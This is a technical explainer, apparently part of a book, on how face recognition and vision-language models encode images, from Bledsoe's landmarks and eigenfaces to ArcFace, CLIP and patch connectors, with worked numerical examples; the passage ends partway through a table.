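A common blur check adds the brightness on either side of a pixel and subtracts twice the pixel's own brightness. Along a sharp edge with values 40, 40, 200, 200, the results for the two middle pixels are 160 and −160. If blur turns the edge into 40, 93, 147, 200, the results are only 1 and −1. Graininess adds sudden changes in brightness, so a noisy picture can score as sharp. Smooth skin has fewer edges than a beard, so a clean-shaven face can score as blurrier than a bearded one in an equally sharp picture. The landmark check can also miss errors if the program aligns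 the face by the eyes alone. The two points marked as eyes then land exactly on their standard positions even when one is really an eyebrow, so the mistake can show only in the positions of the nose and mouth.

Quality measures cannot restore what a photograph has lost, but an operator can use them to decide whether to take another. The operator can rephotograph the woman at the passport desk but has to use her old passport photograph as it is.

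### Why pixels compare badly

Even two good photographs are hard to compare pixel by pixel. Take a row of eight pixels across the woman's eye, with invented brightnesses:

(180, 150, 90, 40, 60, 120, 170, 190)

In a second photograph her face lies one pixel further to the right, and the row becomes:

(190, 180, 150, 90, 40, 60, 120, 170)

All eight numbers have changed, although the eye is the same and the shift is less than 2 mm on her face. The distance between the two rows is 118. A stranger whose eye lies in the original position might give (175, 140, 100, 55, 50, 110, 165, 185), at a distance of only 26. The stranger is also the closer match by cosine similarity, with 0.998 compared with 0.95 for the woman's two photographs. Each number describes a place in the picture, not a part of the face, so the comparison matches her pupil in one photograph with the white of her eye in the other.

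Alignment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because landmarks are rarely located exactly and expressions move one part of a face relative to another. Before modern networks, face recognition researchers mostly looked for a smaller set of numbers that would stay the same when the pixels changed.

### Measurements by hand and by program

Woodrow Bledsoe began this work in the early 1960s. *Woody Bledsoe* (Ballantyne, Boyer and Hines, 1996) counts him among the founders of AI. The documents in *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) start with a proposal to recognise faces from high-resolution pictures that all share one view. By March 1964 he had taken on varied angles and lighting, and had concluded that recognising a large number of people by machine was beyond the technology of the time. One of his approaches was to remove irrelevant variation from the pictures before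 trying to recognise anyone.

Bledsoe's next system relied on a person to locate facial features in the image. The operator marked points such as the centres of the pupils and the corners of the eyes on an electronic tablet, according to History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition*. *The RAND Tablet* (Davis and Ellis, 1964) describes a device of this type that could distinguish a million positions on a ten-inch square. The computer used the marked points to calculate 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, and searched for the stored faces whose distances were most similar.

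These distances depend on pose. The pupils could appear 54 mm apart because the woman has turned her head 30 degrees, or because someone with closer-set eyes is facing the camera. Bledsoe's program therefore estimated how far each head was turned and tilted, then recalculated the distances as they would appear from the front. That calculation needs the depth of the face, which a photograph doesn't record. Bledsoe took the depth from a standard head based on measurements of seven people, so the distances were slightly wrong for anyone whose head differed from the standard.

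In later tests on more than 2,000 photographs, the computer consistently did better than people at matching, according to History of Information. The claim is hard to assess because an intelligence agency funded the original research and little of it was published. The comparison also covers only matching, since people had already located every feature. An operator could process about 40 pictures an hour, so the gallery of a million photographs would take one person 25,000 hours.

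Kanade automated the operator's work. His program turned a photograph into 140 by 208 pixels and marked places where brightness changed sharply, which produced something like a line drawing. It then counted the marks along one narrow strip of the drawing at a time. A strip across the cheeks has two long empty stretches with the marks of the nose between them, and in a vertical strip down the middle, the count peaks at the nose, mouth and chin.

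When a step failed, the program returned to an earlier one and tried again. For example, it sometimes put the sides of the face in the wrong place, especially in photographs of women. The next strip showed no recognisable nose, mouth and chin, so the program searched for the sides again. It eventually located more than 30 points and scanned the eyes, nose and mouth again at higher resolution. It then calculated 16 values that don't change with the size of the picture, namely angles and ratios of distances and areas.

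Kanade tested these measurements on 20 young people, 17 men and 3 women, without glasses or beards. He had two photographs of each, taken a month apart. With all 16 measurements, the program identified 9 or 10 of the 20, depending on the distance formula. After he dropped the three least repeatable measurements, it identified 15 at best. Guessing would get about one right. He used the same photographs to decide which measurements to drop, so the method would probably do worse on new ones.

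Kanade also measured the photographs by hand, and the best result was again 15 out of 20. Better landmark detection alone would therefore have helped little at that stage, because the measurements did not separate people well enough. He tested each measurement by using it to rank the other 39 pictures by how close they were to a given picture. With the program's measurements, the same person's second picture ranked about 14th on average, compared with 20th by chance.

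If the program puts the corner of the woman's eye on her cheek, anyone can see the error in the picture. But Kanade left out the shape of the lips, though he considered it very distinctive, because he could not extract it consistently.

### Rectangles that a program selects

In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector. They specified only a type of feature, and a training program selected the useful ones. Each feature is the total brightness in one rectangle minus the total in a neighbouring rectangle. Eyes are usually darker than the cheeks below them, so the total over the cheeks minus the total over the eyes tends to be a large positive number. If each rectangle has 20 pixels, and the average brightness is 140 over the cheeks and 80 over the eyes, the result is 2,800 − 1,600 = 1,200.

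A detector has to calculate many such sums at every position and size in a photograph. Viola and Jones made this fast by first storing, for each pixel, the total brightness of everything above it and to its left. Any rectangle's sum then follows from the stored totals at its four corners, so a large rectangle takes no more work than a small one. For example, if the total down to the bottom right corner is 900, the part above the rectangle is 400, the part to its left is 300, and their overlap is 100, then the rectangle contains 900 − 400 − 300 + 100 = 300. The 100 is added back because subtracting both parts removes the overlap twice.

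The training program uses a method called boosting. It picks the feature that best separates faces from other pictures, gives more weight to the examples that feature misclassifies, and then repeats the process to pick more features. The detector applies the selected features in stages and drops a region as soon as it fails a stage. If each of ten stages passes 99% of the faces and 30% of everything else that reaches it, the series passes about 90% of faces and six in a million other regions. Most regions fail early, so they need almost no computation.

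Kim and colleagues call the detector a critical breakthrough because it made real-time detection possible, which led to uses in surveillance and consumer electronics. It locates faces but does not identify them, since almost everyone has the pattern it uses, dark eyes above bright cheeks. A turned head or strong light from below can break the pattern, and if the detector misses the woman's face, the recognition system never receives it.

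### Eigenfaces

Earlier, in 1987, Lawrence Sirovich and Michael Kirby had shown that a weighted sum of a few standard pictures can closely approximate a photograph of a face, and in 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland built a recognition system on this idea. The standard pictures, called eigenfaces, are computed from a collection of faces using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. JPEG also describes a picture with weighted patterns, but it uses the same patterns for every subject.

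Four "faces" of two pixels each are enough to work through the method:

(103, 101), (101, 103), (99, 97), (97, 99)

1. **Subtract the average.** The mean face is (100, 100), which leaves the differences (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1).
2. **Measure how the pixels vary.** The variance of a pixel is the average of its squared differences. For the left pixel this is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 4 = 5, and the right pixel also has 5. The covariance is the average product of the two differences, (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 3. It is positive because the pixels tend to be bright or dark together. These values form the covariance matrix, with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5).
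3. **Find the eigenvectors.** An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (5 + 3, 3 + 5) = (8, 8), which is 8 times (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), or 2 times (1, −1). The factors 8 and 2, called eigenvalues, are the variances along the two directions, so the first direction has 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80% of the total.
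4. **Describe a face by its weights.** Dividing each eigenvector by its length, √2, gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first face differs from the mean by (3, 1). Its weight on the first direction is (3 + 1) ÷ √2 = 2.83, and on the second it is (3 − 1) ÷ √2 = 1.41.
5. **Rebuild the face.** Using the first direction alone, the rebuilt face is the mean plus 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), or (102, 102). Adding 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71), which is (1, −1), restores (103, 101) exactly.

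The second face, (101, 103), has the same weight of 2.83 on the first direction, so it is also reconstructed as (102, 102). Keeping one number per face preserves 80% of the variance in this collection, but it makes the reconstructions of the first two faces identical.

A grey photograph cropped to 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 numbers, so the covariance matrix has more than 157 million entries. Turk and Pentland avoided calculating it by using a smaller matrix. If the columns of a table *T* are the photographs with the mean subtracted, the large matrix is *TT*ᵀ, apart from a constant factor. The smaller matrix, *T*ᵀ*T*, has one row and column per photograph, so 300 photographs give a 300 by 300 matrix. If *u* is an eigenvector of the small matrix, so that *T*ᵀ*Tu* = λ*u*, multiplying both sides by *T* gives *TT*ᵀ(*Tu*) = λ(*Tu*), which makes *Tu* an eigenvector of the large one.

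To recognise the woman, the system calculates her weights and finds the stored face whose weights are closest to hers. It can also rebuild her photograph from those weights and compare the result with the original. In the two-pixel example with only the first direction, an input of (120, 80) has a weight of 0 and is rebuilt as (100, 100), which is about 28 away from the original. An error that large suggests that the input is not a face of the kind in the collection.

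Eigenfaces are unusually easy to inspect. Each has one value for every pixel in a photograph, so a program can display it as a picture. Some show a hairline, a moustache or light from one side, while others look little like a face. More usefully, an operator can check the rebuilt face to see what the encoding has kept. If the woman's scar is missing, the weights do not record it.

This visibility helped people notice that the strongest eigenfaces often described lighting. The two-pixel faces show why. Suppose the first and third, (103, 101) and (99, 97), are one woman in bright and dim light, and the second and fourth, (101, 103) and (97, 99), are another woman in the same two conditions. The first direction then measures only the lighting. The second direction separates the women perfectly, with a weight of 1.41 for both pictures of one and −1.41 for both pictures of the other, but it accounts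 for only 20% of the variance. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the pixels vary along them, without using the names of the people in the photographs, so lighting can rank above identity when it changes the pixels more.

Turk and Pentland reported average accuracies of 96% when the lighting varied, 85% when the orientation of the head varied and 64% when its size varied. The drop for size is to be expected, because the method ties each weight to fixed pixel positions. The system coped with the lighting in that test, but a strong light from one side can still give the same person very different weights. Engineers often discarded the first three eigenfaces for this reason, which improved accuracy. In the two-pixel example, discarding the first direction leaves only the number that identifies the women. Real eigenfaces rarely separate lighting from identity so neatly,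 and a discarded one may also contain some information about identity.

Belhumeur and colleagues addressed the problem more directly with Fisherfaces, a method that, as Kim and colleagues explain, finds directions that separate individuals. It uses labels identifying which photographs show the same person to pick out directions along which photographs differ a lot between people but little for one person. In the example it would select (1, −1), although that direction has the smaller variance. Local Binary Patterns, another method from this period, records whether the pixels around each point are brighter or darker than the point itself. If the light halves, a point of 90 with a neighbour of 100 becomes 45 with a neighbour of 50, and the neighbour is still brighter.

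Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces both need good alignment because their weights are sums over fixed pixel positions. The weights change when the woman turns her head or the landmark program marks her eyebrow as her eye. A network with several layers can learn to tolerate more of these changes, but it needs many labelled photographs, and people can no longer view its features directly as pictures.

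## Training a network to encode faces

Like Fisherfaces, the networks now used for face recognition learn from photographs, each labelled with an identity such as "person 4127". Nobody marks the eyes or the jaw, or tells the training program which properties of a face matter.

### What identity labels teach

Most face encoders are convolutional networks, whose layers apply small filters at every position in a picture. A filter is a short list of weights. The blur check described earlier is a filter with the weights 1, −2 and 1. On the row of pixels across the woman's eye, (180, 150, 90, 40, 60, 120, 170, 190), it gives

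(−30, 10, 70, 40, −10, −30)

When her face lies one pixel further to the right, the 70 also moves one place to the right. A later layer that keeps only the largest value gets 70 from both photographs, although all eight brightnesses have changed. The stranger's row gives 65, so this filter alone barely distinguishes the two people. Real layers have dozens or hundreds of filters. Each layer filters the previous layer's results, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

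Training sets the weights in the filters, and the labels determine what the filters respond to. If a photograph taken in daylight and another taken under a lamp are labelled as the same person, the loss falls when the network gives them similar vectors, so training reduces the effect of lighting on the vectors. Properties that differ between people but stay the same across each person's photographs help lower the loss, so the network keeps them. If the same photographs were labelled by facial expression instead, training would keep information about smiles and discard information about identity. As with Pomerleau's roadside grass, the labels cannot prevent the network from relying on an accidental cue, such as glasses that a man wears in every picture.

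A classifier trained on such labels, with one softmax output per person, has no output for someone outside the training set, such as the woman at the passport desk. Early deep systems therefore used the activation of one of the classifier's middle layers as the description of a face. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) objected in *FaceNet* that there was no guarantee this activation would suit new faces. They instead trained the network to produce the description directly as an embedding, a vector learned so that similar inputs lie close together.

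### Triplets

FaceNet turns a face into 128 numbers and scales them so that the vector has length 1. Training uses three photographs at a time: an anchor, a positive, which shows the same person as the anchor, and a negative, which shows someone else. The loss for each triplet is

loss = (squared distance from anchor to positive) − (squared distance from anchor to negative) + 0.2

with negative results counted as zero. The 0.2 is the margin, the amount by which the other person must be further away.

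Suppose the training set includes the woman, and vectors have two numbers instead of 128. Her anchor photograph is at (1, 0), her second photograph at (0.8, 0.6) and a stranger's at (0.75, −0.66). The squared distance from the anchor is 0.40 to her second photograph and 0.50 to the stranger's, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.2 = 0.10. Her second photograph is already closer to the anchor than the stranger's is, but by less than the required 0.2, so training moves her two photographs closer together and the stranger's farther away. Once the squared distances reach, for example, 0.35 and 0.55, the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

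Most random triplets already have a loss of zero, because most strangers look nothing like the anchor. The training program therefore searches for useful triplets within batches of about 1,800 photographs. Always choosing the most similar stranger works badly. Many of these strangers are labelling mistakes, and early in training the network may learn to give every face the same vector. Both distances are then zero and the loss is 0.2, which is lower than the loss on any triplet in the wrong order. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by choosing strangers who were further away than the positive but still within the margin, like the one in the example.

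FaceNet's developers trained the network for 1,000 to 2,000 hours on 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people. FaceNet was right 99.63% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of whether two web photographs show the same person.

### Angular margins

The number of possible triplets grows very quickly with the number of photographs. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) went back to a classifier with one output for each person in the training set and changed its loss so that it also produces a good embedding.

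In the last layer of such a classifier, each identity has its own list of weights. ArcFace scales these lists, and the photograph's vector, to length 1. Each list then acts as a centre for one person's photographs, and the weighted sum is simply the cosine of the angle between the photograph and the centre. If θ is the angle to the correct centre and θⱼ the angle to another person's centre, the loss is

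loss = −ln [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) ÷ ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + sum of e^(s·cos θⱼ) over all other identities ) ]

Deng and colleagues set the scale *s* to 64 and the margin *m* to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The scale is necessary because cosines never exceed 1. With 85,000 identities and no scale, a photograph exactly on its own centre and at right angles to all the other centres would get a softmax share of only 0.00003.

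The margin deliberately makes training harder. Suppose a photograph lies 60 degrees from the centre for the person it shows and 75 degrees from the nearest other centre.

- **Without the margin**, the correct identity scores 64 × cos 60° = 32 and the other scores 64 × cos 75° = 16.6. The loss is almost zero, so training leaves the photograph where it is.
- **With the margin**, the correct identity scores 64 × cos(60° + 28.6°), or about 1.5, while the other still scores 16.6. The loss is now about 15, although the photograph is nearer to the right centre.

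Training therefore has to reduce θ, the angle between the photograph's vector and the centre for the correct person. If the other angle stays fixed, the correct score exceeds the competing score only when θ is below about 46 degrees. In the ArcFace experiments, θ started near 90 degrees and ended near 30, where the correct score is 33 even with the margin.

After training, engineers discard the centres and keep the network, which turns any face into 512 numbers. To compare two photographs, a system encodes both and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports these similarities for one ArcFace encoder on LFW. The average was 0.71 between photographs of the same person and 0.004 between photographs of different people, so the vectors of different people were almost at right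 angles on average. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because the formula also counts each photograph's similarity to itself, which is always 1.

FaceNet established the practice of training a network to learn an embedding directly from identity labels, and many systems still use ArcFace's kind of loss, 112-pixel crop and 512-number output. According to Kim and colleagues, losses with a margin inside the softmax give the best results, and losses that compare photographs directly, as FaceNet's does, are now mostly useful as additions.

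### What the 512 numbers are

The crop contains 37,632 pixel values, about 73 times as many numbers as the encoder's output. A recognition system stores this output, the embedding, as a template for later comparison. At four bytes per number, a template takes about 2,000 bytes, so the gallery of a million people needs about 2 gigabytes. Deng and colleagues' larger network encoded an aligned face in 15.4 milliseconds. At that rate, encoding the gallery would take a little over four hours, compared with 25,000 hours for Bledsoe's operator.

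No single one of the 512 numbers need mean anything. The ArcFace loss depends only on angles, and rotating all the vectors and centres together changes none of them. Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the woman's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and her sister's is (0.6, 0.8), and that the first number happens to record the width of the jaw. One possible rotation replaces (*x*, *y*) with

(0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*)

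The woman's vector becomes (0, 1) and her sister's becomes (−0.28, 0.96). Their cosine similarity is still 0.96, so every comparison gives the same result, but the first number no longer gives the width of the jaw. Jaw width now lies along a direction that combines both numbers. Adding 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second recovers the original values, 0.8 for the woman and 0.6 for her sister.

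The loss is equally low for every rotation, so it does not favour one in which the entries match properties that people have names for. The same holds for FaceNet, whose loss depends only on distances. An entry may still match a nameable property by chance, or because part of the network favours some rotations over others. Deng and colleagues' network, for example, rescales each of the 512 numbers separately just before the end, which can have this effect. Because the loss does not fix the rotation, templates from two separately trained encoders are not directly comparable. An operator who changes the encoder normally has to encode the whole gallery again, although Schroff and colleagues trained a new network whose vectors were compatible with an old one's.

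### Loss, backbone and embedding size

Developers can now train an encoder with any of several margin losses. CosFace subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle, so with a margin of 0.35 the photograph at 60 degrees scores 64 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 9.6. AdaFace adjusts the margin to the quality of the photograph, so that training puts less weight on faces too blurred for anyone to recognise. MagFace uses the length of the vector before scaling as a measure of quality, and UniFace is designed to produce one similarity threshold that separates matching from non-matching pairs for everybody. A recent variant, *ExpFace* (2025), changes the margin but keeps the 112-pixel crop and the 512 numbers.

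These losses now differ little in accuracy. Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, trained the same network with four of them on MS1MV2, a set of 5.8 million photographs. Average accuracy on five standard tests ranged from 97.00% to 97.17%. Training with ArcFace on Glint360K, a set of 17 million photographs, raised its average from 97.14% to 97.60%, and its accuracy on a test with varied facial hair from 91.7% to 95.7%. Builders who already use a margin loss will usually gain more from better photographs than from switching to another loss.

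The network that computes the embedding, called the backbone, is usually a residual network. This is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. The main alternative is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and uses information from all of them to process each one. Kim and colleagues find that neither is better overall. Transformers are slightly more accurate on some tests but need more training photographs, and they are slower. On one consumer graphics card, a mid-sized transformer encodes about 640 faces a second, while a 50-layer residual network encodes over 1,400. One network for phones is 60 times smaller than a standard one and only 0.28 percentage points less accurate on LFW, though LFW is now too easy to reveal much.

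A developer with few labelled faces can start from a network trained on general pictures. Kim and colleagues report that with photographs of only 1,000 people, a transformer trained from scratch scored 70.0% on the standard tests, while CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, scored 90.8% after adjustment. With 4 million photographs, CLIP's advantage disappeared.

Larger embeddings require more storage and search time, and the evidence that they improve accuracy is weak. At the same rate of false matches, FaceNet accepted 87.9% of matching pairs with 128 numbers and 85.6% with 512, but Schroff and colleagues considered the differences between sizes statistically insignificant. They also stored each of the 128 numbers in a single byte without losing accuracy, which would shrink the gallery to 128 megabytes. Kim and colleagues cite further work suggesting that faces need far fewer than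 512 numbers.

### Real and synthetic training faces

Large face collections come from the web. WebFace42M, the largest that Kim and colleagues list, has 42 million photographs of 2 million people. At this size nobody checks the labels by hand. Programs collect pictures by searching for names, group similar faces and treat each group as one person, so some labels are wrong. The people in the pictures often did not agree to this use, and the creators of two widely used sets, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, withdrew them for lack of consent.

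Training on more photographs improves accuracy, but the gains shrink as the training set grows. On IJB-C, a test described below, Kim and colleagues report best results of 89.8% for encoders trained on half a million photographs, 97.8% for 12 million and 98.0% for 42 million. FaceNet's accuracy had risen by 9 percentage points when its training set grew from 2.6 to 26 million photographs, and by 1 point when it grew from 26 to 260 million.

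Synthetic faces could avoid the problem of consent. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025) make them by running an encoder in reverse.

1. They train a generator to rebuild real photographs from the 512-number vectors that an existing encoder gives them.
2. They draw random vectors to serve as new people, and keep those whose cosine similarity to all the others is at most 0.3. This is easy in 512 dimensions, where most random vectors are nearly at right angles.
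3. They change each vector slightly to get further pictures of the same invented person, and adjust the head's pose and the picture's quality.
4. They discard any picture whose similarity to a real person in the generator's training set exceeds 0.4.

An encoder trained on 4 million of these pictures averaged 94.88% on the five standard tests. An encoder trained on the half a million real photographs in CASIA-WebFace averaged 94.79%, and one trained on 4 million real photographs averaged 97.23%. Synthetic training therefore rivalled only the smaller real set, and did so with eight times as many pictures. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) describes synthetic training more broadly as rivalling real photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) concludes that synthetic sets outperform some real sets but not the large ones.

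Wu and colleagues think the main weakness of earlier synthetic sets is that pictures meant to show one person often look like several people, so a network trained on them is in effect learning from wrong labels. Using synthetic faces also improves privacy only partly, because the team's generator and the encoder behind it both learned from millions of real faces.

### Accuracy on hard photographs

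Many face tests use pairs of photos, half of the same person and half of two different people, so guessing scores 50%. Researchers choose the similarity threshold that works best on nine tenths of the pairs, apply it to the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth. Other tests fix the rate of false matches or require the system to find the right person in a gallery. The results below come from different encoders, so they show how hard each test is rather than how one system does on all of them.

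| Test set | Design | Recent result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Pairs of web photographs, mostly of good quality | 99.7% of pairs right | Wu and colleagues |
| CFP-FP | Pairs with large differences in head angle, frontal against profile | up to 99.3% of pairs right | Kim and colleagues |
| AgeDB-30 | Pairs taken 30 years apart | 97.5% of pairs right | Wu and colleagues |
| Hadrian | Frontal portraits with varied facial hair | 91% to 96% of pairs right | Zang and colleagues |
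| Eclipse | Frontal portraits with varied lighting | 82% to 84% of pairs right | Zang and colleagues |
| CTTS | Pairs showing either one twin or both | 73% to 77% of pairs right | Zang and colleagues |
| IJB-C | Sets of pictures and video frames | 98.0% of true matches accepted, with 1 in 10,000 false matches | Kim and colleagues |
| TinyFace | Faces of about 20 by 16 pixels, searched in a gallery | right person first in 75.8% of searches | Kim and colleagues |
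| IJB-S | Surveillance video, searched in a gallery of good photographs | right person first in 73.0% of searches | Kim and colleagues |

LFW no longer separates good encoders from better ones. Even in 2015, five of the 13 supposedly matching pairs that FaceNet rejected were mislabelled in the test. The results on Eclipse are more surprising. Its photographs are sharp, frontal and neutral in expression, yet differences in lighting alone still cause errors on about one pair in six. Tolerance of lighting is one of the main things that training on identity labels is supposed to produce.

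**Twins.** *AHAN* (2026) calls identical twins the hardest case for face recognition and finds that no method solves it in all conditions. Zang and colleagues' test has 12 photographs of each person in 80 pairs of celebrity twins. More than half of the pairs differ by a visible mole, freckle or scar. To see whether an ArcFace encoder used such marks, the researchers erased one mark from all the photographs of one twin and encoded them again. The vectors barely changed, and the same happened with two other pairs. Kim and colleagues describe embeddings as blending all visible cues, including scars, but this experiment suggests that small marks contribute little. The woman's scar may therefore have almost no effect on her 512 numbers, even if it is visible in the crop.

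Training does little to make the network use marks such as moles. Zang and colleagues estimate that far fewer than 1% of the people in training sets are identical twins, and the network can usually tell unrelated people apart without such marks. Training programs also flip pictures at random, so a mark on the left cheek appears on the right half the time. The researchers retrained the encoder without flipping, but accuracy rose only from 76.5% to 78.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on synthetic faces makes the problem worse, because the rules that keep invented people dissimilar also exclude twins. Only one of the synthetic sets that Wu and colleagues tested did better than guessing on a twins test, scoring 50.15%, compared with 64.2% for a set of 4 million real photographs.

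**Ageing.** Wu and colleagues' encoder, trained on 4 million real photographs, got 0.3% of LFW pairs wrong and 2.5% of pairs taken 30 years apart. The woman's passport photograph is not that old, but a shorter gap also raises the error rate. An encoder can learn to ignore ageing only if its training photographs show the same people over many years.

**Low quality.** When Schroff and colleagues shrank faces to 40 by 40 pixels, the share of matching pairs that FaceNet accepted fell from 86% to 38%. Kim and colleagues note that with surveillance pictures, networks have to rely on coarse cues such as beards and hair colour, which many people share. Accuracy falls further when the search covers more people. In their experiment on IJB-S, the right person came first in 62.0% of searches among 202 people, and in 48.4% after they added 10,000 strangers.

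**Masks.** A mask hides the mouth and part of the nose, and it makes strangers look more alike by covering much of each face with the same cloth. Training programs often blank out random patches of each picture so that the network cannot depend on any one part of the face. Zang and colleagues cite studies of sunglasses and facial hair in which accuracy improved noticeably once at least 20% of the people in the training data were shown with the feature being studied. Adding masked faces to the training data may help in the same way. Zang and colleagues estimate that doing the same for twins would take at least 60,000 pairs, which is too many to collect using real photographs.

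Training lowers the average loss, so a group with few training photographs has little influence on the result. Suppose 1% of the photographs show people from one region, and a change to the weights would raise the loss by 0.5 for them but lower it by 0.01 for everyone else. The average changes by 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 0.5, or about −0.005, so training makes the change. The group also supplies few examples of similar-looking strangers for the network to learn to separate, so its members' vectors may end up too close together.

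Researchers disagree about whether synthetic faces help with this. Kim and colleagues report that, in a series of research competitions, synthetic faces were useful for reducing differences between groups. Wu and colleagues found larger differences in accuracy with synthetic training sets than with real ones. A builder can in principle generate as many faces from each group as needed, but a generator that produces faces at random is likely to repeat the imbalance in the photographs it learned from.

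## Encoding images for general vision and language models

A face encoder only has to tell people apart, but a general model has to answer questions its designers didn't anticipate, such as whether the woman is wearing glasses, how many buttons her coat has or what is written on her name badge. General models therefore usually keep a separate vector for each part of the picture, and most start from an encoder trained on captioned images.

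### Cutting a picture into patches

The usual encoder is a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Suppose the woman's photograph is 896 pixels square, with her pupils 125 pixels apart, and a program shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels.

1. **Cut.** With patches *P* pixels wide, a picture of height *H* and width *W* gives *HW* ÷ *P*² patches. Here that is 224 × 224 ÷ 16² = 196. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, and covers about 32 mm of her face, roughly the width of an eye.
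2. **Project.** The network multiplies the 768 numbers by a learned table of weights to get a vector. In the smallest version this vector also has 768 entries, but that is a coincidence, and larger versions use 1,024 or 1,280.
3. **Add a position.** Each of the 196 places in the grid has its own learned vector, which the network adds to the patch's vector. Without it, a face with the eyes below the mouth would give the same set of vectors as a normal one.
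4. **Mix.** In each of the following layers, an operation called self-attention lets every patch draw on all the others. The layer calculates a score for each pair of patches, converts the scores to shares with softmax, and uses the shares to average information from the other patches. A patch on the woman's left eye may, for example, take a lot from her right eye and little from the wall behind her.

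The network works on patches rather than pixels because self-attention on 196 patches involves 38,416 pairs, while on the image's 50,176 pixels it would involve 2.5 billion.

A convolutional filter covers only neighbouring pixels, so the network's design already reflects which parts of the picture are close together. A vision transformer has to learn this from examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on 1.3 million photographs, they were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable residual networks. After training on 303 million, the largest transformer classified 88.55% of test photographs correctly, compared with 87.54% for a large residual network that had needed about four times as much computing.

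### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Each encoder produces one vector of length 1. For a batch of *N* pictures and their *N* captions, the training program calculates the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption and multiplies it by a scale *s*. The loss is

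loss = −½ × [ average over pictures of ln(share of the right caption) + average over captions of ln(share of the right picture) ]

where the shares come from softmax over the scaled similarities.

Take a batch of two, with invented similarities and a scale of 10:

| | "a woman wearing glasses" | "a dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the woman | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.10 | 0.25 |

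In the rows, the woman's photograph scores 3 with its own caption and 2 with the dog's, so the right caption gets a share of 0.73. The dog's photograph scores 1 with the woman's caption and 2.5 with its own, so the right caption gets 0.82. The negative logarithms of these shares average 0.26. In the columns, the right pictures get shares of 0.88 and 0.62, and the negative logarithms average 0.30. The loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.28, whereas guessing would give ln 2, or 0.69. Training raises the similarities of the two true pairs and lowers the other two. The similarity between the woman's photograph and the dog's caption falls the most, because that caption has the smallest share for its true partner.

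CLIP learns its scale during training, starting at about 14 and rising to at most 100. A real batch has 32,768 pairs, so CLIP has to match each caption to one of 32,768 pictures. Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise objects a third as fast as a simpler network that ignored word order. Replacing word prediction with the matching task in the simpler network made learning four times as efficient again.

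Because sentences and pictures share one space, an operator can search by description without anyone labelling the photographs for features such as scars beforehand. The system encodes the million gallery photographs once, encodes "a woman with a scar on her chin" and ranks the photographs by their similarity to that sentence. The same method can classify pictures if someone writes a sentence for each category. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known residual network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network was trained on.

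The captions also limit what CLIP learns. "A woman wearing glasses" is enough to pick out the photograph from a batch of dogs, cars and beaches, so the loss hardly rewards encoding how many buttons she has. The loss would reward such details if the batch contained captions that differed only in a number, or only in left and right, but such pairs are rare on the web. Few captions mention small scars either, so the operator's search may well fail.

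### Connectors

A language model turns each token of its input, such as a word or part of a word, into a vector. The most common way to add a picture is to insert its patch vectors alongside the token vectors of the question. Patch vectors and token vectors differ in length and meaning, so a small trained network called a connector first converts the patch vectors into the form the language model uses.

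*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares the connectors of three open models, each of which starts from 576 patches. LLaVA turns each patch vector of 1,024 numbers into one token of 4,096 numbers. Idefics2 condenses the whole picture into 64 tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL merges each square of four neighbouring patches into one token, leaving 144. Fewer tokens mean less computation for the language model, which usually has far more weights than the encoder.

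Some ways of merging patches lose more information than others. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a system that joins the vectors of four patches in a square end to end before shortening them, and claims that this loses little information because neighbouring patches are so alike. Google's Gemma 3 averages blocks of 16 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). If a vector entry that responds to scars is 1.6 for one patch and 0 for the other 15, the average is 0.1, regardless of which patch contains the scar. The encoder can reduce this loss, because its attention layers may already have spread the information to other patches.

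Resolution has changed too. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces the Qwen models from a fixed input of 448 by 448 pixels and a fixed number of tokens to versions that accept pictures of any size and use more tokens for larger ones. *VTCBench* (2025) gives formulas for several such models. For the woman's photograph at its full 896 by 896 pixels, the documented designs work out as follows:

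| Model | Patch width | Patches per token | Tokens | Width of face per token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14 pixels | 16 | 256 | 28 mm | *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* |
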